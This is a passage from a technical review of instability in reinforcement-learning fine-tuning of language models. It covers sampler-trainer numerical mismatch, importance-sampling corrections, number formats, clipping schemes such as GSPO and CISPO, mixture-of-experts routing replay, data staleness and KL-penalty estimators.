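where $p$ is the training engine's probability and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two engines' log odds. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a token with $p=0.99$ has a ratio of 1.006, while one with $p=0.01$ has a ratio of 1.64. Across millions of tokens, the typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by less than a factor of two between likely and unlikely tokens, so the large ratios occur mainly where the model is unsure.

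If the engines are set up properly, $k$ averages 1 over the sampled tokens and its logarithm has a median close to 0, so checking these values is a useful test of the software. Yu and colleagues once found a median far from 0 with every method they were comparing. The training engine had fallen back on an attention kernel that let responses packed into the same sequence attend to one another.

### The diagnosis from tool-using runs

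Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem in a September post about failed runs at ByteDance. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to solve problems over several turns using a tool. Each step used 64 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. Four runs learned steadily for a while before their gradients exploded and their rewards collapsed.

The usual fixes didn't help. Some runs were on-policy, with one update per batch, so reusing old responses couldn't explain the failures. Liu and colleagues therefore suspected the mismatch between the sampling and training engines.

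Tool use may make the gap more harmful. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool output pushes the policy into unfamiliar text, where it writes low-probability tokens, and that the problem compounds over successive turns. A given difference in log odds changes the ratio most for low-probability tokens.

The evidence in the original post was circumstantial, since the collapse could have caused the growing gap. Showing that the mismatch caused a collapse required a run without the mismatch. Liu and colleagues have since revised the post to limit its claims to the runs that support them and to correct several derivations.

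### An experiment that removed only the mismatch

VeXact, the sampling engine introduced in the *Zero-Mismatch Reference* paper of May 2026, made that experiment possible. It uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine, FSDP, and keeps the tile sizes and the order of addition the same for every batch size. Its log probabilities match those of the training engine bit for bit.

The first experiments used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with one update per batch. REINFORCE leaves out clipping and repeated updates, which could have hidden or distorted the effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on competition mathematics, once with VeXact and once with the standard engine vLLM.

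The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary (or *dense*) model, was also clearly more stable with VeXact.

This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse, because the sampling engine was the only difference between the runs. It doesn't show how often mismatch causes collapses elsewhere. The experiments covered only mathematics, and REINFORCE lacks protections that most production recipes have.

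Adding clipping didn't solve the problem. The researchers next trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, making four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, they tried both common ways of obtaining the old probability in the importance ratio:

- In *recomputation*, the training engine evaluates the sampled tokens again before the first update. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665.
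- In *bypass*, the training engine uses the probabilities that the inference engine recorded during sampling. The reward fell to about 0.4 and didn't collapse further.

VeXact was also more stable with two other random seeds, a different training set and a Llama model.

### Why recomputation and bypass both fail

Suppose the inference engine samples a token with probability 0.10, but the training engine assigns it 0.05. The token appears in the data twice as often as it would if the training engine had done the sampling, so its gradient should get half the usual weight.

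Recomputation puts 0.05 in the denominator of the importance ratio. Before the first update the ratio is 0.05/0.05, or 1, so the token gets twice the correct weight. In the vLLM run, these errors shifted the loss more for penalized tokens than for rewarded ones, so they biased the updates as well as making them noisier.

Bypass puts 0.10 in the denominator, which gives the correct weight of 0.5. But clipping uses the same ratio to measure how far the policy has moved. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a penalized token with a ratio of 0.5 gets no gradient, even though training hasn't changed the policy yet.

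The *Zero-Mismatch Reference* paper gives another reason for the failure of bypass. The gradient improves the probabilities that the training engine computes, but the next responses come from the inference engine, where the same change in the weights may have a different effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics for 10 steps and checked how each update changed the log probabilities of the tokens used in that update. With vLLM, the log probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

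The zero is surprising because, even with exact arithmetic, updates on other tokens can push a token the wrong way through shared weights, as Deng and colleagues found for whole responses. The percentage also counts tiny movements the same as large ones, though rounding could easily reverse the direction of a tiny movement. The test shows that the engines respond differently to an update, but the 17.3% is a poor measure of how much learning was lost.

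Two common estimates of the KL divergence are $-\log\rho$ and $\rho-1-\log\rho$, where $\rho$ is the importance ratio. In the recomputation run, both stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward fell by half. Under recomputation, these estimates compare the training engine's current probabilities with its own earlier ones, so they can't detect a disagreement with the inference engine. Both rose noticeably in the bypass run, where the old probabilities came from the inference engine. Monitoring KL therefore doesn't replace logging $\delta_t$ itself, including its largest values.

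### Matching the kernels or changing the number format

Using identical kernels removes the mismatch at its source, so the loss needs no correction. But training is slower, because kernels with fixed tiles can't adapt to the batch size. Someone also has to write and maintain matching kernels for each model design and training engine. Teams that find VeXact too slow for full runs can still use it in a short comparison to check whether a faster remedy is working.

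Changing the number format takes much less work. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) recommends replacing bfloat16 with the older FP16 format, which also uses 16 bits but divides them differently.

| | bfloat16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the exponent (range) | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for the fraction (precision) | 7 | 10 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
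| Largest number | about $3.4\times10^{38}$ | about 66,000 |

FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16. In the earlier example, both orders of addition give 1.0059 in FP16. However, its range is narrow, so small gradients round to zero. Training software prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number. Most training frameworks already support this, although overflow could still be a problem in very large models.

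Qi and colleagues measured the mismatch on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's long responses to competition problems. Over whole responses, it was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in bfloat16. They then trained the model on 1,460 problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With bfloat16, GRPO's accuracy on these problems peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, and then collapsed. With FP16, accuracy reached 99%.

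Another comparison kept training in bfloat16 and changed only the inference engine's number format. More precise sampling kept the run stable for longer, and 32-bit sampling prevented the collapse but was nearly three times slower. This supports the numerical explanation, because the training engine's arithmetic stayed the same. FP16 didn't make the untrained model noticeably better at the problems, so the gain came from training.

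Using the same number format in both engines can matter as much as using a precise one. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports on mixture-of-experts training with 8-bit sampling, which is faster. When training stayed in bfloat16, the mismatch grew with model size. Using the 8-bit format in both engines effectively removed the part of the mismatch caused by rounding to 8 bits.

### Weighting or rejecting samples

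If the mismatch between the engines can't be removed, the training software can correct for it by multiplying each token's gradient by its ratio $k$. In the example above, this restores the weight of 0.5. But the exact correction can be very noisy, because a single token with a huge ratio can dominate the batch. In Yu and colleagues' runs on a small mixture-of-experts model, gradient spikes averaged 70 with the exact correction and 2.5 without correction.

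The correction is much noisier when it uses the ratio for the whole response. Li and Liu (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, show that its variance can grow exponentially with response length. If the squared ratio averages 1.001 per token and the tokens are independent, the squared ratio for an 8,000-token response averages about 3,000. About 3,000 responses are then as informative as one response without mismatch.

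*Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) limits the noise by capping the ratio, often at 2. *Masked importance sampling* removes the gradient of any token or response whose ratio is too large. Both methods bring back some bias. They also correct the gradient only for the policy as the training engine computes it, but users will get responses from an inference engine.

Experiments have given conflicting results about which correction prevents collapse. In the bfloat16 tests by Qi and colleagues, token-level TIS delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Masking whole responses prevented it, but learning was slow, and accuracy stopped at 95% on the training problems and 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 99% and 39% for FP16. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that token-level TIS was the only correction they tried that prevented a collapse in Qwen3-4B-Base. The two groups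 used different models and different numbers of updates per batch, so a correction that worked in one recipe may not prevent collapse in another.

The VeXact experiments suggest combining the two approaches, because capping token ratios at 2 and also rejecting responses with a large accumulated gap kept the reward close to that of the VeXact run. The cap applies to the gap between the engines and ordinary clipping applies to the movement of the policy, so the two limits don't interfere with each other. Rejecting responses by how far the current policy had moved from the sampler worked less well. The paper sets the rejection threshold at 0.001 and writes the score as a sum over tokens. Applied to a sum, that threshold would reject almost every long response, so it probably applies to an average.

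A fixed cap also treats tokens unevenly, because a modest disagreement can push unlikely tokens over it, while likely ones hardly ever reach it. Yu and colleagues instead use *calibrated importance sampling* (CIS), which caps the ratio at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $\lambda=2.3$. The cap is 2.15 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1.023 for one with probability 0.99. A small floor on $1-p$ stops the cap from acting on rounding errors.

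They compared the main remedies on three mixture-of-experts models. The table shows average accuracy (%) over five mathematics benchmarks and three seeds.

| Treatment | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 in both engines | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
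| Token ratio capped at 2 (TIS) | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Responses dropped if their ratio is outside 0.5 to 2 | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| Tokens dropped if their ratio is outside 0.5 to 5 (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS has the highest average on every model, but its lead over the best alternative is only 0.4 to 0.7 points, close to the variation between seeds. Each run lasted only 87 updates on school mathematics, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens. The collapses described above took longer to develop, so the table is better evidence about accuracy in short runs than about protection from collapse.

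The weak result for FP16 doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues' finding that it helped a mixture-of-experts model, because they combined it with importance sampling. In these models, greater precision may not stop the sampling and training engines from choosing different subnetworks.

Badly chosen limits can do more harm than the mismatch. On Qwen1.5-MoE, dropping whole responses discarded 95% of them. A fixed cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as CIS did but reduced average accuracy to 8.9%, far below the untrained model's. It therefore helps to log how many tokens or responses a correction changes, as well as whether the run remains stable.

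### Does the mismatch come from the optimizer?

Zhang and colleagues challenged the numerical explanation in February 2026. They argue that the mismatch grows as training changes the weights, rather than being a fixed background error, and that lowering the learning rate can control it.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics with one update per batch. At around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch rose sharply. The gradient had also been growing, although it should shrink as a model fits its training data. They concluded that noise increasingly dominated the gradient. When they cut the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed low and the run didn't collapse in the same way.

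Their explanation starts from a standard bound on the improvement from one update. For a small learning rate $\eta$, useful progress is roughly proportional to $\eta$, while the damage from noise is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the progress but cuts the damage to a quarter.

A low learning rate wastes time early on, when training is still stable, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a signal to tell them when to lower the rate. In both their models, average response length roughly tripled within a few steps, around step 110 for the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 for the 8-billion-parameter one. They prove that mismatch can change the gradient by at most a constant times $T^2$, where $T$ is the response length. One factor of $T$ comes from adding up the errors at each token, and the other from the growing difference between the texts the two engines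 would have written by that point. Tripling the length raises this limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow much less.

Their schedule halves the learning rate at a fixed interval, set to 1.8 times the step at which response length surges, until the rate reaches a tenth of its starting value. This stabilized both models and improved their best validation scores. The factor of 1.8 is only a rough guide, because it comes from testing three intervals on each of two related models. On the smaller model, an interval of 204 steps worked, but one of 250 only delayed the collapse.

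FP16 didn't prevent the collapse in this setting, but the learning-rate schedule did. This counts against the claim that changing the format is enough, though the cause could still be numerical, since FP16 reduces the mismatch without removing it. The learning-rate results are also ambiguous, because smaller updates slow down almost every kind of instability. The paper's mismatch measure adds up the gaps over a whole response, so it can rise just because responses get longer.

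The measurements by Yu and colleagues support part of each explanation. They found a mismatch between the two engines on models that had not yet gone through their reinforcement learning runs, so the optimizer can't have created this initial gap. The difference in log odds exceeded 1 for 0.03% of tokens in a dense model and 1.1% in a mixture-of-experts model. Scoring the same response twice on the training engine gave exactly the same result, so the mismatch came from differences between the engines, not from random variation in the training engine.

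But the gap did depend on training. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the largest log-probability gap in a batch stayed around 10 in the uncorrected runs and reached 16 to 38 in the corrected ones, as their policies became more certain. The TIS runs had the largest gaps, yet they earned a higher training reward than the uncorrected runs and had no large gradient spikes. However, Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before every collapse. A rising gap is therefore a reason to look more closely at a run, but not enough to stop it.

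The numerical difference between the engines is therefore the source of the mismatch, and training affects how large the mismatch becomes and how much damage it does. The VeXact results are the best evidence that the numerical difference is the source, because removing it prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. Lowering the learning rate is still sensible when a team can't change its engines, and Zhang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy even in a run that TIS had already stabilized. Nobody has yet repeated their runs with a zero-mismatch engine. If the gradient noise still grew and the model still collapsed, the mismatch in their runs would have been mostly a symptom of the instability.

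## Limiting how far each update moves the model

Even if the sampling and training engines match perfectly, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses as soon as its weights change. Smaller steps, fresher data, clipping and a KL penalty all limit this difference. How tight the limits need to be depends on how far the policy can move before the usual token-by-token objective stops being a good guide to the reward.

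### Why the token-level objective needs small steps

An exact correction for old data would weight each response by the importance ratio of the whole response. In December 2025, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team derived the token-level objective from this. Write the importance ratio of token $t$ as $\rho_t=1+\delta_t$. The ratio for the response is then

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{s<t}\delta_s\delta_t+\dots$$

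If every $\delta_t$ is tiny, the products of two or more are negligible and only $1+\sum_t\delta_t$ remains. The gradient of $\delta_t$ is $\rho_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, so the gradient of the expected reward $J$ becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb E\Big(R(x,y)\sum_t\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with a separate ratio for each token. The exact gradient would multiply each token's term by the ratio for the whole response.

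The two gradients can differ greatly on old data. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the response's ratio is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, while the first-order formula gives 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11. The token-level gradient weights each token by only 1.01. If each token's ratio is 1.0001 instead, the response's ratio is about 1.105 and the formula gives 1.1.

Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. If half the tokens have a ratio of 1.01 and half have a ratio of 0.99, the response's ratio is 0.95. The figure of 21,000 is therefore an extreme case, but a reward does push all the tokens of a response in the same direction. The exact weight is too noisy to use in practice.

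Zheng and colleagues split each ratio into two factors:

$$\rho_t=\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{rollout}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

The first factor is the numerical gap between the engines. The second is *staleness*, which grows with every update after sampling. The methods below are meant to limit staleness.

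### Clipping tokens, clipping responses or capping weights

PPO-style clipping applies to each token separately, so it doesn't limit change that accumulates across tokens. In the example, every token's ratio is 1.01, well inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping has no effect.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed clipping whole responses instead. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

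$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Without the exponent, a few tokens could change the ratio greatly, and responses of different lengths would need different limits. Averages vary much less than single-token ratios, so the limits are very tight, at 0.9997 and 1.0004.

CISPO, which *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced, never drops a token. It caps the token's weight and treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient:

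$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big(\sum_t\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,\hat A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The sg (stop-gradient) operator marks the term treated as a constant, and the full objective also divides by the number of tokens in the group. The table shows how the three methods treat a response with a positive advantage, assuming a CISPO cap of 2.

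| Response | Token clipping at 1.2 | GSPO at 1.0004 | CISPO with a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, all with ratio 1.01 | Keeps every token | Drops the response | Keeps every token at weight 1.01 |
| 1,000 tokens, one with ratio 3 and the rest 1 | Drops one token | Drops the response | Keeps every token, one at weight 2 |
| 10,000 tokens, one with ratio 3 and the rest 1 | Drops one token | Keeps the response | Keeps every token, one at weight 2 |

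GSPO is the only one of the three that responds to the accumulated change in the first row, but its limit on the whole response is looser for longer responses. A mean ratio of 1.0004 allows a 1,000-token response to become 1.5 times as likely and a 10,000-token response 55 times as likely. The weights of the responses it keeps are usually so close to 1 that GSPO filters responses more than it corrects for old data.

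In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues argue that a token ratio can't correct a distribution because it uses only one sampled token. This argument is weak because one weighted sample, though noisy, is right on average for the next token, and a batch averages out much of the noise. The Qwen team later derived a sound justification for token ratios when the changes are small, and found that token-level clipping worked adequately.

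The experimental case for GSPO is better. GSPO reached higher accuracy than GRPO for the same compute on a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with four updates per batch. It also clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The GSPO paper infers that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy, but the two methods differed in their importance weights, clipping limits and unit of clipping, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

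MiniMax reported a different problem with token clipping. In its GRPO runs, words that often begin a change of direction, such as "However" and "Wait", started with low probabilities and quickly reached high ratios. Clipping then removed them from the rest of the 16 updates on each batch. MiniMax's CISPO method keeps these tokens, and on Qwen2.5-32B it matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps.

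*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax kept CISPO for its next models, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance of the recent algorithms. The risk is that CISPO doesn't limit how far it raises the probability of rewarded tokens. A token that has already tripled in probability still gets pushed up at the maximum weight. The weight on a penalized token shrinks along with its probability, which slows further decreases.

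### Why mixture-of-experts models are more fragile

The router in a mixture-of-experts model scores the subnetworks, or experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When two experts nearly tie for the last of these spots, a tiny change in the scores can swap them and change the token's probability sharply. The first-order approximation is accurate only when probabilities change little, so these swaps can make it inaccurate even when the weights have barely changed.

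According to the GSPO paper, each update changed about 10% of the experts that a 48-layer model used for the same response. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, found similar routing instability without an update. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine and ran them through another with identical weights. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was about 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model.

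These figures are evidence against the GSPO paper's suggestion that GSPO could use the inference engine's probabilities directly. A KL divergence of 0.0015 means that the training engine's log probability is lower than the inference engine's by 0.0015 per token on average. The GSPO ratio would then start at about 0.9985, below the lower limit of 0.9997, and GSPO would drop most penalized responses before the first update. Using the inference engine's probabilities would therefore require wider limits or closer agreement between the two engines' probabilities.

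*Routing replay* prevents expert swaps by recording which experts processed each token during inference and using the same ones during training. If a layer uses two of four experts and the inference engine scores them 2.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 0, it picks the first and second. If the training engine scores them 2.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 0, it would pick the first and third without replay. Replay makes the training engine use the first and second, but the engine still computes their shares (0.73 and 0.27) from its own scores. The router can therefore keep learning how to weight the chosen experts.

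There are two versions of replay:

- R2 records the experts that the *training* engine picks with the old weights. It removes swaps caused by updates.
- R3 records the experts that the *inference* engine picked during sampling. It removes swaps caused by updates and by differences between the engines.

In the test by Ma and colleagues, R3 halved the KL divergence between the engines, to nearly the dense model's level, and made large discrepancies about ten times rarer. It slowed training by only 3.45%.

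Both versions can add bias because they train the model with fixed experts, while the finished model will choose its own. On the first update of a batch, R2 adds no bias because the old and current weights are the same, but R3 may already use different experts from the ones the training engine would choose. On later updates, both versions may do so. R3's bias on the first update may matter less than it seems, because users also get their responses from an inference engine.

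### What stayed stable as the data got older

In their December study, Zheng and colleagues tested these methods in runs that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total. They started from a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B model and trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems. Every update used 1,024 responses. To make the data older, they generated two, four or eight times that many at once and split them into mini-batches, using each response once.

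Their basic algorithm weights each token by its full ratio, capped at 5. It clips based only on the staleness factor, with limits of 0.8 and 1.27, so a mismatch between the engines can't trigger clipping. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses a similar design as one of its baselines.

| Updates per batch | Best combination | What went wrong with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Importance correction alone | Training collapsed quickly without the correction, and R3 brought no gain |
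| 2 | Correction, clipping and R2 | Training collapsed early without clipping or without replay, and R3 did worse than R2 |
| 4 | Correction, clipping and R3 | Training collapsed early without clipping or without replay, and R2 did worse than R3 |
| 8 | Correction, clipping and R3 | R2 did worse than R3 |

R2 also failed to keep training stable when the data was oldest. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the bias of R3 outweighs its benefit when data is fresh, and that the balance reverses as data gets older. The results fit this explanation, though they come from one model and one type of task.

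The collapse without importance correction may happen only when the sampling and training engines differ greatly. The researchers sampled in an 8-bit format and trained in bfloat16 as a stress test. That choice could also explain why Ma and colleagues, who sampled in bfloat16, did see gains from R3 in on-policy training. Their runs were also short, at no more than 180 steps.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that CISPO can be unstable because it doesn't clip. They tested a similar method without clipping, which caps the weights and drops no tokens, rather than CISPO itself. MiniMax nevertheless trained a far larger mixture-of-experts model with CISPO and 16 updates per batch. The two teams may have differed in their caps, their learning rates or how closely their training and inference engines agreed. MiniMax had first fixed a precision problem between its engines. CISPO is therefore worth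 testing, but success with it in one setup doesn't mean clipping is unnecessary in another.

Once training was stable, on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores, but training on older data let the team use more processors and finish sooner.

### Repeating a batch, splitting it or waiting for it

Data gets old when a trainer makes several passes over the same responses, splits a large batch into mini-batches, or runs generation and training at the same time so that responses arrive late. Some of these do more harm than others, even when the number of updates since sampling is the same.

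*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) compared making several passes over a batch with splitting it into mini-batches, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems. With GRPO, instability appeared at around eight passes per batch, and most configurations had collapsed by 16. Splitting a batch into eight mini-batches and using each once did not cause a collapse. Training with four passes was stable without splitting but could collapse with it.

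A likely reason is that repeated passes push the same tokens in the same direction, so their ratios compound as in the 1.01 example, whereas with splitting each update pushes on different responses. The result may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, where Zheng and colleagues saw collapses with as few as two mini-batches when they left out clipping or replay.

The study also tested a replacement for clipping, called CFPO. It maximizes

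$$\rho\hat A-\frac{|\hat A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2$$

for each token. With an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the derivative with respect to the ratio is 1 when the ratio is 1, falls to 0.5 at 1.1 and reaches 0 at 1.2. At 1.3 it is −0.5, so the objective pulls the token back, whereas ordinary clipping would only stop pushing it. CFPO remained stable at eight passes, but two of the three model sizes broke down at 16. Accuracy on MATH500 was similar to GRPO's, and accuracy on GSM8K was lower for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. CFPO therefore tolerates more reuse without giving a better model.

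*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested asynchronous delay, which the clipping-free study did not. It capped the lag, meaning the number of updates between the policy that wrote a response and the policy being trained on it. In the first 400 steps with Qwen3-8B, a higher cap slowed learning, most clearly when the cap was 8.

They also divide the lag into two parts. *Generation staleness* builds up while the model is generating a response, and *waiting staleness* builds up after the response is finished. Suppose policy versions 10, 11 and 12 each generate a third of a response, and the trainer uses the response at version 15. The average generation staleness is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1, the waiting staleness is 15 − 12 = 3, and the total is 4.

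Waiting staleness brings no benefit once the trainer has enough data to stay busy. PACE, a method from Li and colleagues, discards finished responses when too many pile up. If 1,000 are waiting and the target is 800, it aims to reject 20%. Rejecting the oldest would remove many long responses, which often come from hard problems, so PACE counts generation staleness less if the updated policy still gives similar probabilities to the part already written.

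PACE improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 18.7% over unfiltered asynchronous training in the same time. It matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. The comparison kept the split of processors between generation and training fixed. If responses keep piling up, a team could also move some processors from generation to training to avoid generating responses it would discard.

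Other systems limit the lag directly. Li and colleagues describe AReaL, which restricts how far generation can run ahead of training, and DORA, which allows only a fixed window of policy versions. Two other methods adjust the update. M2PO limits the average squared importance weight, and VCPO lowers the learning rate when a few heavily weighted responses dominate the batch. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead tightens the clipping range only for tokens whose probabilities have changed most, because a tight range for all tokens would slow learning on the others, and a loose one would let the probabilities of the least reliable tokens change too much.

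### Using a KL penalty to limit total drift

Clipping measures change relative to the policy that generated the current batch. That policy is different for each batch, so small changes can add up. A token that becomes 20% more likely with each batch is about six times as likely after ten batches. A KL penalty limits the total change because it measures distance from a fixed reference policy.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with and without a penalty. Without the penalty, the reward rose, then dropped suddenly while the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. With a fixed penalty, the reward and the divergence both levelled off early.

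The jump may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause, since a policy that breaks for any reason ends up far from the reference. In a third run, the starting model lightly corrected the policy's responses, and the policy also learned from the corrections that scored higher. The policy's KL divergence kept growing while its reward rose steadily, so a large distance is not harmful in itself.

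The exact KL divergence between two policies would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from the sampled tokens. The two usual estimators are

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)},\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}-1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

The estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the true KL divergence. Suppose the reference gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The true KL divergence is 0.193. For A and B respectively, $k_1$ is 0.470 and −0.916, and $k_3$ is 0.095 and 0.584. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, each pair averages 0.193. Many people prefer $k_3$ because it varies less and is never negative.

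An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. A change in the weights alters both the estimate for each response and how often the policy writes that response:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E(k)=\mathbb E(\nabla_\theta k)+\mathbb E(k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta)$$

Software that puts the penalty in the loss and differentiates it gets only the first term, while software that subtracts the penalty from the reward as a plain number gets only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the first mistake in several open-source projects and papers. They also warn that some implementations ignore how an early token affects the penalty on later ones.

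*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations with on-policy training. The table shows the results alongside the gradient each combination gives in the two-token example. The correct gradient with respect to A's logit is +0.22, and a positive value pulls the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient in the example | Result in training |
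|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | +0.22 | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.08 | Partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength |
| $k_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO | +0.30 | Stable, with lower scores |

In the example, the negative gradient means that $k_3$ in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference, although it is meant to keep the policy close. This term penalizes B most, because B has become rarer than it was under the reference, and the penalty makes B rarer still. With $k_1$ in the loss, the average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds only noise.

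Putting $k_3$ in the loss gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. This gradient still pulls the policy towards the reference, which probably explains why GRPO runs are usually stable despite the error.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta=0.05$, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions (both relative gains). Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. Some of these gains may come from a weaker penalty rather than a more accurate gradient. In the two-token example, the penalty from $k_3$ in the loss is about a third stronger at the same $\beta$, and larger values of $\beta$ lowered scores in these experiments. A fairer test would tune $\beta$ separately for each method.

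A third estimator, $k_2=\tfrac12\big(\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)^2$, gives the correct gradient of +0.22 in the example when placed in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that the gradients of $k_2$ stayed smooth throughout training, but it studied a different kind of language model, one based on diffusion. Shah and colleagues didn't test $k_2$.

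A KL penalty is most useful when data is old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct asynchronously on number puzzles, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward. It was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, with a $\beta$ of only 0.005, even though neither gives an exact gradient on old data. When training was on-policy, a code-reasoning run did best with no penalty.

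### Choosing the settings in order

The **learning rate** is best set first, because it scales the change in every token's probability and so affects how much the other limits need to restrict. If halving it also halves each token's change, the ratios in the 1,000-token example fall from 1.01 to 1.005, and the response's ratio falls from 21,000 to about 150. A value of $10^{-6}$, which Shah and colleagues used throughout, is a reasonable starting point for full fine-tuning. Comparing learning rates with one update per batch keeps old data from affecting the result.

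One update per batch is a sensible default unless generation is holding up the run. In that case, it is better to try splitting a larger batch into several updates before making repeated passes over a small one. In an asynchronous system, it helps to set a maximum lag and to log the staleness that builds up during generation separately from the staleness that builds up while finished responses wait, because slow generation and a backlog need different remedies.

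**Clipping** does nothing on the first update after sampling, so its settings matter only once the number of updates per batch is fixed. For a dense model, the simplest default is token clipping with limits near 0.8 and 1.28, and the higher upper limit also slows the loss of entropy. A mixture-of-experts model needs more protection. R2 with clipping suits two updates per batch and R3 suits four or more, while GSPO avoids the need to store expert choices. CISPO is worth trying if you see in the log that clipping keeps removing the same rare but useful tokens.

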